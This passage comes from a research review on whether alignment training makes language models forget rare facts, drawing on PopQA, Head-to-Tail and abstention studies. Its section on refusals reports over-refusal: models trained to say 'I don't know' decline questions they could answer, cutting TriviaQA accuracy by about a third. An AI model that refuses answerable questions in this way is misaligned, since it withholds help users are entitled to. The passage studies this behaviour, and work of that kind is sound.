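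This is evidence against wholesale erasure, at least for the facts tested. But the statements were about which country a city is in, which number is larger, or what a Spanish word means in English, and such facts appear often in pretraining data. The model also only had to recognise whether a statement was true. The comparison discarded the weaker half of the effects, so it could miss small shifts, and a small shift is enough to lose a fact when the correct answer is only slightly ahead of a wrong one. The method would work equally well on statements about obscure people, provided that the base model can tell the true ones from the false.

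### Which stage of training is responsible

Developers seldom publish full training details for an aligned model, so comparing it with its base model can't show whether SFT, preference training or safety training caused a change. This makes the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 hard to interpret, since the tuning data, methods and amount of training could all have changed between the two.

A few studies do separate the stages. In the tests by Wu, Khan and colleagues, the base Mixtral model scored 83.2%, the version with only SFT 83.5%, and the version with DPO 81.7%. If DPO did any damage, it was slight. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) compared the SFT version of their Chinese assistant, ChatGLM, with versions that had also gone through DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most early RLHF. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. On professional knowledge,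 the six-billion-parameter model improved from 4.80 after SFT to 5.64 with DPO and 5.93 with PPO. The 32-billion-parameter model slipped from 7.47 to 7.27 with either method.

On about 50 knowledge prompts, human raters preferred the larger model's PPO version 36% of the time and its SFT version 14%, and called the rest ties. The higher ratings may not reflect more accurate facts, because the PPO version's replies were also longer, averaging 380 tokens against 306. Hou and colleagues did observe what they call capability forgetting, but in skills other than factual recall. After RLHF, the model sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format used by software, and called itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM. They countered this by mixing a small number of human-written answers into RLHF, much as Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining text.

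*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) separates the methods most clearly. It trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters with each method and tested them on four sets of factual questions. The training was meant to improve recall, so it was more favourable to facts than ordinary alignment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and on SimpleQA, a set of short questions designed to be difficult.

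| Test | Model | Before | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| PopQA | OLMo 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| PopQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.0 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| SimpleQA | OLMo 2 7B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

DPO hardly changed PopQA scores, while SFT and reinforcement learning raised them by about 5 to 8 points. Preference training therefore need not reduce recall, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can increase it. But the average can rise even if recall of the least popular subjects falls, and detecting that would require scores sorted by popularity. On SimpleQA, no method moved any model by more than 0.8 points. The models started at 4% to 5%, so they knew too few of the answers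 for a loss to be visible.

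## Results sorted by popularity, and why benchmark averages hide the tail

The three main question sets that separate famous subjects from little-known ones are PopQA, EntityQuestions and Head-to-Tail. Of the papers that introduced them, only the Head-to-Tail paper tested base models alongside their tuned versions, and those models date from 2023. Newer reports give PopQA scores after each stage of training, but each score is a single average over all questions.

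### How the three tests rank facts

All three tests start from a database of facts with three parts, such as (Emma Lehmer, place of birth, Samara), and turn each fact into a question with a fixed template. Birthplace questions differ only in the subject's name, so any difference in accuracy between two of them comes from the subject or the answer.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the researchers built PopQA because popular subjects dominate older datasets such as Natural Questions, a set of real web searches. They drew facts at random from 16 Wikidata relations, including occupation, director and country, and recorded each subject's monthly page views. They marked a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

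Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, sorted PopQA into groups by page views and tested a pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, an open model:

| Monthly page views | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 1,399 | 25.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5,791 | 11.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 4,259 | 19.6% |
| Over 10,000 | 2,807 | 50.6% |

The rarest group scored higher than the two next-rarest groups, probably because of guessing. Models score well on some relations, such as country and sport, even for obscure subjects, because a name often suggests a nationality and a few answers cover most cases. For questions about colour, "red" is a good guess. If the rarest group contains many such questions, its score measures guessing as much as recall, and a change after alignment could come from either.

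Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built EntityQuestions to test search software. They chose 24 relations and up to 1,000 facts for each, keeping only facts that an existing dataset had matched to a sentence in Wikipedia. Each fact therefore appears in Wikipedia at least once, which PopQA does not guarantee. They also left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender, which removes some of the easiest guesses. To rank subjects, they counted links to each subject's Wikipedia page and formed eight groups with roughly the same total number of links, so the top group contains a few heavily linked subjects and the bottom group many obscure ones.

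Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge for *Head-to-Tail*. They ranked subjects by votes or views where a source recorded them, and otherwise by the number of facts or works listed. They then split each ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For film titles on the database IMDb, the head is the 767 most popular, the torso is the next 4,113, and the tail is the remaining 7.5 million (99.94%). The test has the same number of questions, about 6,000, from each part.

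### Four base models and their tuned versions

Sun and colleagues compared two sizes of LLaMA with Vicuna, its instruction-tuned version, and two sizes of Falcon with Falcon-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of questions each base model answered correctly, followed by the percentage for its tuned version.

| Pair | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B → Vicuna 7B | 19.0 → 16.2 | 11.7 → 9.6 | 5.4 → 4.3 |
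| LLaMA 13B → Vicuna 13B | 22.0 → 14.0 | 14.8 → 8.8 | 6.3 → 4.7 |
| Falcon 7B → Falcon-Instruct 7B | 14.5 → 11.5 | 9.2 → 5.6 | 4.8 → 3.4 |
| Falcon 40B → Falcon-Instruct 40B | 16.2 → 16.7 | 11.2 → 11.5 | 4.9 → 4.3 |

Working out the losses in points, and then as a share of the base model's score, gives two different orders:

| Base model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2.8 points (15%) | 2.1 points (18%) | 1.1 points (20%) |
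| LLaMA 13B | 8.0 points (36%) | 6.0 points (41%) | 1.6 points (25%) |
| Falcon 7B | 3.0 points (21%) | 3.6 points (39%) | 1.4 points (29%) |
| Falcon 40B | gain of 0.5 (3%) | gain of 0.3 (3%) | 0.6 points (12%) |

The tail lost the fewest points in three of the four pairs, but it lost a larger share of its original score than the head did in three of the four. The exception was LLaMA 13B, whose head lost a larger share than its tail. The torso did worst in two pairs, which a simple "rarest first" rule does not predict.

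Measuring losses in points is misleading here because the tail scores start so low. LLaMA 13B lost 8.0 points on head questions, more than its whole score on the tail. Measuring the share of known facts lost avoids this floor effect, but lucky guesses distort it. If two points of LLaMA 7B's score in each group came from guesses that Vicuna also got right, the share lost would rise from 20% to 32% in the tail, but only from 15% to 16% in the head.

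With about 6,000 questions in each group, the difference in shares between head and tail is less than two standard errors in every pair, if we treat the two models' answers as independent. The four pairs weakly support the hypothesis when we use shares, but none establishes it alone.

Sun and colleagues' prompt told models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident, so some of the losses may be facts that the tuned model withheld. We can calculate how often each model gave no answer from its percentages of right and wrong answers. LLaMA 13B gave no answer to about 1% of head questions and 2% of tail questions, while its tuned version, Vicuna 13B, gave none to 31% and 25%. Tuning therefore made the model more reluctant to answer questions about famous subjects than about obscure ones. In Falcon 40B, tuning raised the rate more for tail questions, from 49% to 61%, than for head questions,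 from 47% to 53%.

Falcon 40B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose after tuning, from 31% to 35% in the head and from about 10% to 11% in the tail. The 0.6-point fall in its tail score could therefore come entirely from answering "unsure" more often. Vicuna 13B's accuracy on attempted tail questions stayed at about 6%. It should have risen if Vicuna had declined the questions it knew least about, so Vicuna either declined almost at random or also lost some facts.

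The prompt can affect scores more than the tuning does. Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT two worked examples with each question, then replaced one of them with an example of the same type as the question. The share of correct answers rose from 29.4% to 38.3% in the head and from 9.5% to 15.4% in the tail. The tail score's relative gain was 62%, about twice that of the head, although the model had not changed. If a prompt suits a base model better than its tuned version, or the reverse, the tail will show the largest relative change.

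These four pairs also test only one part of alignment, because Vicuna and Falcon-Instruct had instruction tuning but no preference training. Developers have since changed how they choose tuning data.

### PopQA scores after each stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes scores for every stage of its training. *Tulu 3* (2024) applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. RLVR rewards a model only when a program can confirm that its answer is correct, for example in mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies nearly the same recipe to the institute's own models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on PopQA.

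| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 23.6 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.4 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tulu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed the score in five of the six models. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu lost 2.3 points during DPO, answering about 330 fewer questions correctly, a 5% drop. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it did not occur in the larger Tulu, and DPO raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from 35.4 to 36.4.

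Wang and colleagues' breakdown of PopQA helps show how much a stable average could hide. If a model with OLMo 3 7B's scores lost a fifth of its correct answers about subjects with 100 to 1,000 monthly views, its average would fall by 0.9 points. The same relative loss among subjects with fewer than 100 views would lower the average by 0.5 points, close to the 0.4 points that OLMo 2 7B lost between SFT and the end of training. The table therefore rules out a collapse of rare knowledge during DPO or RLVR, but it doesn't rule out the loss of a fifth of correct answers about the most obscure subjects.

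Neither table includes a PopQA score from before SFT, so they cannot show damage from that stage. This matters particularly for safety training because all six models scored highest on the developers' safety tests straight after SFT, between 88% and 95%, and the scores then slipped. Any effect of the safety examples on rare facts had probably occurred before the first PopQA score.

Models that share a base model can differ far more than one model does between training stages. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 20.2 on PopQA, against 29.1 for Tulu 3 8B. At 70 billion parameters the two recipes scored almost the same, at 46.4 and 46.5, but Nemotron, which Nvidia trained further from Meta's 70B Instruct model, scored only 36.4. This 10-point drop isn't strong evidence of damage, because the test doesn't measure recall alone. *Tulu 3* warns that many of its lowest scores come from models that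 ignored the format of the worked examples. It counts an answer as correct only if it matches exactly, so a model that replied with a full sentence could fail even if it remembered the fact.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison with a base model in *PretrainRL*. They used PopQA and a second set of facts from Wikidata to test Qwen3-4B before and after Alibaba's full alignment. They also used beam search, which tracks the most probable answers as the model writes, to check whether the correct answer was among the top 50.

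| Test | Measure | Base | Aligned | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Correct answers | 13.1% | 10.7% | 18% |
| PopQA | Correct answer in the top 50 | 31.6% | 24.1% | 24% |
| Wikidata facts | Correct answers | 20.7% | 18.1% | 12% |
| Wikidata facts | Correct answer in the top 50 | 67.0% | 55.2% | 18% |

The top-50 scores fell by a larger share than the ordinary ones, as the ceiling did in Khalil and Mourad's test of lake and place areas. Beam search doesn't sample randomly, so an unlucky draw can't explain the loss. Style could still explain part of it, because a conversational model may fill more of its 50 places with rewordings of the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues did not sort either set by popularity, and the aligned model had gone through every training stage, so the loss can't be tied to a single one.

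Liu and colleagues also showed that preference training on facts can make a model less accurate on them. They paired the correct answer to each PopQA question with popular wrong answers that the model tended to give, and trained three base models on the pairs with DPO. Accuracy on PopQA fell from 13.1% to 9.7% in Qwen3-4B, from 16.3% to 13.1% in Qwen3-8B, and from 23.7% to 15.7% in Llama 3 8B, even though the training included the test questions and their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that when the correct answer starts out very improbable, DPO can satisfy its objective by making the wrong answer even less probable, without making the correct one more probable. This would hurt rare facts most, since their correct answers start out least probable. But the same method raised accuracy on the Wikidata facts by 13 to 27 points in all three models, so the outcome depends heavily on the data.

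### Reinforcement learning gains by popularity

The clearest recent results by popularity come from reinforcement learning, and they show gains at every level. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, trained six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 6,621 factual questions, using a method called CorVer. It combines three rewards:

1. The final answer earns a reward if it matches a reference answer and a penalty if it does not.
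2. The reply earns a reward for having the required format.
3. Each sentence earns a reward based on how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. A pair that never appears together earns −0.2, one to four appearances earn −0.1, five to 19 earn nothing, and 20 or more earn +0.1.

The third reward uses frequency as a rough guide to truth. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 81% were correct when the pair appeared at least 20 times, compared with 24% when it never appeared. The rule therefore penalises true statements about rare facts. A sentence that gave Lehmer's birthplace as Samara would probably lose points, and only the reward for a correct final answer could offset that loss.

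This looks like a recipe for losing the tail, yet accuracy on PopQA rose in every quarter of the questions. Averaged over the six models, the gains were:

| Quarter of PopQA by popularity | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Least popular | 7.0 |
| Second | 5.2 |
| Third | 7.6 |
| Most popular | 12.3 |

The most popular quarter gained the most points in every model. As with losses, the order can change when gains are measured as a share of the starting score. Fan and colleagues' main results do not include the starting score for each quarter, but OLMo 3 7B answered about 51% of questions about PopQA's most popular subjects and 12% of those about subjects with 100 to 1,000 views. With similar starting scores, a 5-point gain on the obscure subjects would be a larger relative increase (more than two-fifths) than a 12-point gain on the famous ones (about a quarter).

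The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning must harm rare knowledge. It is weaker evidence about ordinary alignment, because the training rewarded correct facts. The Llama and OLMo models had also already been through instruction tuning, so the training may have restored facts that instruction tuning had made harder to recall. The gains are also net of new errors. Fan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered some questions correctly for the first time but now got others wrong, sometimes because familiar background knowledge led it away from the relevant fact. They did not report whether the new errors were more common among obscure subjects. The least popular quarter also gained more than the one above it, which may reflect better guessing, since OLMo 3 also scored higher in the rarest group than in the next.

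For comparison, Fan and colleagues trained four of the models with KnowRL, an existing method that also rewards abstaining when appropriate. The table compares its effect on three tests of factual recall, ranging from TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly about well-known subjects, to the much harder SimpleQA.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 → 50.2 (13% lost) | 18.5 → 15.2 (18% lost) | 2.2 → 1.5 (32% lost) |
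| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 → 71.1 (5% lost) | 32.0 → 29.2 (9% lost) | 5.7 → 2.4 (57% lost) |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3 → 44.1 (16% lost) | 17.7 → 11.4 (36% lost) | 3.0 → 0.5 (84% lost) |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.8 → 62.2 (2% lost) | 21.5 → 18.2 (15% lost) | 3.0 → 2.5 (19% lost) |

In all four models, the share lost was smallest on TriviaQA and largest on SimpleQA, as the hypothesis predicts. This pattern is more consistent than the results for Vicuna and Falcon. But the tests differ in more than popularity, and SimpleQA's scores are so low that a few dozen questions can change the share a great deal. Much of the loss may also come from refusals, which earn no credit on these tests. Fan and colleagues report that longer training with KnowRL made Qwen3 4B refuse more often.

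### Niche subjects and other languages

Popularity rankings within a field can hide how rare the whole field is. In Sun and colleagues' test, Llama 2 70B correctly answered 12.9% of questions about the most popular entities in academic research, but 33.9% of questions about films in the middle popularity group. A well-known conference or scholar probably has far fewer mentions on the web than a moderately successful film. A model could therefore lose "head" facts in a niche subject because they are rare in its training data, and a test that pooled all subjects would count this as evidence against the hypothesis that rare facts are lost first.

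The same problem arises across languages. A mayor or a football club may be famous among speakers of a language with little text online, yet appear only a few times in a model's pretraining data. The popularity-sorted comparisons above do not cover such cases, because they use English questions and mostly facts from Wikipedia or Wikidata. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B before and after their own training, which combined DPO with further pretraining. Its score fell by 1.8 points on a Chinese exam and by 0.4 on MMLU, which is in English. But Chinese has plenty of text online, the exam is multiple choice, and the training was not a standard alignment recipe.

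Wang and colleagues also do not test other languages or specialist fields such as law. A useful experiment on alignment would be to ask the same questions in a low-resource language before and after each training stage, with popularity measured in that language, because English page views would put many of the facts in the wrong popularity group.

### How an average hides the tail

The change in an average score depends on how many of the questions are about rare facts. If w is that fraction, then

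$$\Delta_{\text{average}} = w\,\Delta_{\text{rare}} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{common}}$$

where each Δ is a change in accuracy. Take a test of 1,000 questions in which one in ten is about a rare fact. The numbers below are invented.

| Questions | Number | Correct before alignment | Correct after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 900 | 720 | 730 |
| Rare facts | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 740 |

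The model has lost half of the rare facts it knew, but its score is 74.0% both before and after training. A gain of 1.1 points on common facts cancels the loss, and a model could easily gain that much by learning to answer in the expected format. Even without that gain, the score would have fallen only to 73.0%. The standard error of a score near 74% on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so most researchers would report no change.

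Multiple choice makes the measured drop even smaller. With four options, a model that can recall 20 of the 100 rare facts and guesses the rest will get about 40 right. If it then loses ten of those facts, it will get about 32.5 right. Half of its rare knowledge has gone, but its score on rare questions has fallen by less than a fifth.

Reporting the 100 rare questions separately helps, but a drop from 20% to 10% is only about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Comparing the answers question by question is much more sensitive. If ten answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 500 times. Harmon and colleagues used this method on whole tests, and it would be just as easy to apply within popularity groups.

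Losses of rarer facts take larger tests to detect. If a base model answers 5% of tail questions correctly and its aligned version answers 4%, the model has lost a fifth of its score. Detecting that loss at two standard errors takes about 3,400 tail questions if we compare only the totals. Head-to-Tail has about 6,000, and PopQA has about 7,200 on subjects with fewer than 1,000 monthly views. A general exam with a few dozen obscure questions is far too small to detect it. Harmon and colleagues found losses in their Culture and Knowledge categories, but those tests had little connection to rare facts, so the results don't show whether aligned models lose them.

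*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that GPT-3 scored 35% on PopQA as a whole, against 25% for GPT-Neo 20B, a smaller open model. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they scored 19% and 16%. Most of GPT-3's 10-point advantage came from well-known subjects, so a reader who saw only the overall scores would have overestimated how much it knew about obscure ones.

An average can also hide losses on popular subjects. Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B on Wikipedia text that another model had rewritten. With one rewriting method, the overall PopQA score rose from 23.1% to 25.7%, but accuracy on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views fell from 50.6% to 48.7%. The drop may be noise, but researchers need the breakdown to see such losses when the overall score rises.

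Every fixed set of questions also leaves out the facts that nobody thought to ask about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead asked 20 models to write down what they knew about a subject, and compared the results with facts taken from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. No model produced more than 35% of the reference facts. This method can capture obscure details about famous people, which PopQA and Head-to-Tail mostly miss. In a study of alignment, however, a tuned model may list fewer facts because it has learned to be brief, not because it has forgotten them. Giordano and Razniewski also excluded subjects with short Wikipedia articles, so the most obscure people are missing, and they did not compare base models with aligned ones.

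*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) shows the same averaging problem under controlled conditions, in a different kind of training. Lu and Zhang trained small models from scratch in two number formats, the usual 16-bit one and a 4-bit one that needs less computation. Developers usually judge such formats by validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lu and Zhang taught the models facts about invented people, divided into nine equal groups whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times.

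The two formats differed in loss by only about 0.5%, but the 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many mentions of a fact to recall it equally well. When Lu and Zhang mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the loss differed by about 2% and the 4-bit models needed 1.52 times as many mentions. On the web text, models in both formats learned few of the facts that appeared eight times or fewer, so the result applies to facts with roughly 10 to 100 mentions.

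The difference did not show up in the loss because the loss weights each fact by how often it appears. People with 256 biographies made up a ninth of the population but half of the text about individuals, and those with 128 accounted for another quarter. The models had already learned these people well in both formats, so slower learning hardly changed their loss. People with a single biography also made up a ninth of the population, but only 0.2% of the text.

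Lu and Zhang studied how models acquire facts in pretraining, so their experiment is not evidence that alignment makes models forget them. But the same weighting affects alignment when developers mix pretraining text into the training, as Ouyang and colleagues did, and use the loss on that text to check that the model has kept its knowledge. The loss could stay almost level while the model lost many facts about people like Lehmer, because those facts make up so little of the text.

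## Refusals, hedging and confident guesses after preference and safety training

Alignment can make a model less likely to state a rare fact, or more likely to invent one, even when its weights still hold the correct fact. Either change can look like forgetting. Most of the studies below measure these changes without sorting questions by popularity, so they show how rare facts could seem to disappear but not how often this happens.

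### Training a model to say "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) set out the basic method for teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer, which is to test the model on its own instruction data, find the questions beyond its knowledge, and train it to decline them.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that the method cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%, and on Natural Questions from 24.65% to 15.93%. Both scores fell by just over a third because the model began to decline questions it could have answered. Zhu and colleagues call this over-refusal and identify two causes.

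One cause of unnecessary refusals is that similar questions get opposite labels. A model might be able to give one number theorist's birthplace but not another's. Its internal representations of the two questions are nearly identical, yet training pushes it to answer one and decline the other. The other cause is that a model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning. When Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the MMLU questions it answered most reliably, it improved on 69% of the questions it had been getting mostly wrong. Labels fixed before training would have taught it to decline some questions that it was becoming able to answer.

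Both problems should affect half-known facts most. A model that always recalls a fact keeps the original answer as its training target, and a model that never learned the fact has no correct answer to lose by declining. If a model gives the right answer on 30% of attempts, a single check will label the question "I don't know" 70% of the time. Rare facts are probably half-known more often than common ones, since models favor the right answer over alternatives by a wider margin when a fact is common.

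Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, reduced over-refusal by selecting training examples more carefully. For open questions, it samples ten answers and measures how often they are right and how much they agree. It trains the model to answer "I don't know" only to questions on which the model is usually wrong and its answers vary most, leaving out any on which the model improved during a trial round of training.

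Trained caution can also depend on the prompt. *R-Tuning* describes refusal as a general skill that carries over to new tasks, but *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a case in which it did not. Only half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When all the test prompts left out this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. A model could therefore seem to have forgotten many rare facts under one prompt and few under another. For example, Sun and colleagues' prompt invited models to answer "unsure", and Vicuna 13B did so far more often than its base model.

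### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

Accuracy alone can hide a large change in behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was two percentage points less accurate than o4-mini but made about a third as many errors. It would have matched o4-mini's accuracy by guessing on the questions it declined and getting only 4% of them right, so its lower accuracy is weak evidence that it knew less. The comparison is also between two different models, not one model before and after abstention training.

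Longer reasoning can also change how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend more time reasoning, left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind the 2025 post of the same name, that most tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer usually scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses will therefore score higher. In OpenAI's example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

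A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability q of being right gains on average by answering only if

$$q - k(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is more than 75% sure.

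Even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence would then appear to lose rare facts first. In this invented example, the model is equally likely to be right on every question in a group, and the penalty is 1.

| Questions | Chance of being right | Correct if it always answers | Correct if it answers only above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about famous people | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 100 about obscure people | 30% | 30 | 0 |

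Suppose a model answers 100 questions about obscure people and gets 30 right, then declines all 100 after preference or safety training. Its accuracy drops from 30% to zero without any loss of knowledge, and it also stops giving 70 wrong answers. A base model has not been trained to abstain, so if its accuracy is compared with that of a cautious aligned model, some of the drop will come from refusals.

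Recent models show how far accuracy and caution can diverge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Their prompt tells models that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. They define two main measures besides accuracy:

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

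Here c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. In the original test, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best reached 4.8. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led a revised version with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a lower net score of 46.

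The published measures imply that Gemini answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Claude answered 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Gemini declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions. It would have matched Claude's accuracy by answering about a quarter of those correctly, so Claude's nine-point lead may reflect more willingness to answer as well as more knowledge.

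### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Gemma 2 models for what triggers a refusal. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. For instance, the unknown-entity feature was active for the invented film title "20 Angry Men", and the known-entity feature for "12 Angry Men".

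Ferrando and colleagues found these features using the base model, then altered them in the chat version. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the two-billion-parameter Gemma declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism, because a signal from the base model controlled refusals in the chat model. Alignment may therefore teach a model to refuse questions about little-known people without changing what it has stored about them.

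In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread:

1. A question in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as the invented Michael Batkin, strengthens them.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress them, and the model answers.

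When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. It also guessed, saying that Batkin played pickleball, when they gave it an unfinished sentence instead of a question. An aligned model that declines such questions loses the points a base model gets from lucky guesses, without losing any knowledge.

A model's response is harder to predict when it knows only a little about a person. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write, but when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name weakly activated the known-entity features, and suppressing those features eventually made the model decline.

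These examples suggest that the switch depends more on whether the model recognises the name than on whether it knows the fact. If so, alignment might lead a model to decline to give Lehmer's birthplace even if it has stored "Samara", because her name is unfamiliar. It might also lead the model to confidently invent a name for Obama's school basketball coach, because Obama's name is familiar.

This prediction has little direct support. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, and Anthropic's two examples are only case studies. Anthropic's researchers also had to change the features by much more than the features normally vary, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

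The signal may do more than trigger a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, especially in the parts of the network that retrieve facts about it. A model that treats Lehmer as unfamiliar might therefore fail to retrieve "Samara" even when it tries to answer. Ghosal and colleagues describe a similar retrieval failure in models that learn to ignore names.

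### Longer answers and lost formats

Preference training can also make a model more likely to invent facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this on Llama 2 70B in *FLAME* by asking for biographies of 183 people, splitting each biography into separate claims and checking them automatically. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per biography.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual accuracy score |
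|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| After SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Meta's own chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

The DPO stage trained the model to follow instructions, and the reward favoured detailed replies. The biographies became 22% longer on average. They contained more correct facts, which is evidence against widespread forgetting, but the number of wrong facts grew faster. A study that reported only the share of correct claims would show a decline, mainly because the model attempted more claims.

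Models are most likely to invent such facts about obscure people. After standard DPO, the model wrote a detailed biography of the American actress Marianne McAndrew with many errors, while the SFT version wrote a shorter one. All versions wrote mostly accurate biographies of Ji Sung, a better-known South Korean actor. These are only two examples, and the averages above do not separate famous people from obscure ones.

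Lin, Gao and colleagues traced part of the problem to training answers that contained facts new to the model. In a pilot with Llama 2 7B, they used DPO to train the model to prefer biographies written with the help of a search system over its own. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but the trained model averaged 34.9 wrong facts, compared with 23.7 for a model given SFT on similar biographies. Their method, FLAME, instead uses the base model's own answers to factual questions in SFT and adds pairs ranked by accuracy to DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote a shorter biography of McAndrew. It averaged 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 wrong ones, and followed instructions about as well as the standard version.

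In another experiment, some preference-trained models scored badly on questions they had recently learned to answer. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, among them the yes-or-no set BoolQ, then gave it instruction tuning and preference training and tested it again. They compared DPO with several related methods, including their own, RoPO, which rotates the weights while preserving the angles between neurons.

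| Model | BoolQ | Average of all eight sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction and preference training | 74.2% | 85.0% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 83.8% |
| KTO | 44.5% | 76.2% |
| SimPO | 33.6% | 70.5% |
| R-DPO | 25.3% | 70.4% |
| RoPO | 74.7% | 85.4% |

Yang and colleagues read some of the replies and found models giving the text of an option instead of choosing it, or answering "Sorry, I don't know." They attribute the losses to models forgetting the task format and understanding questions less well. The BoolQ scores support that explanation. A model that had forgotten every answer and guessed would score about 50%, so 25% suggests that many replies were in the wrong form.

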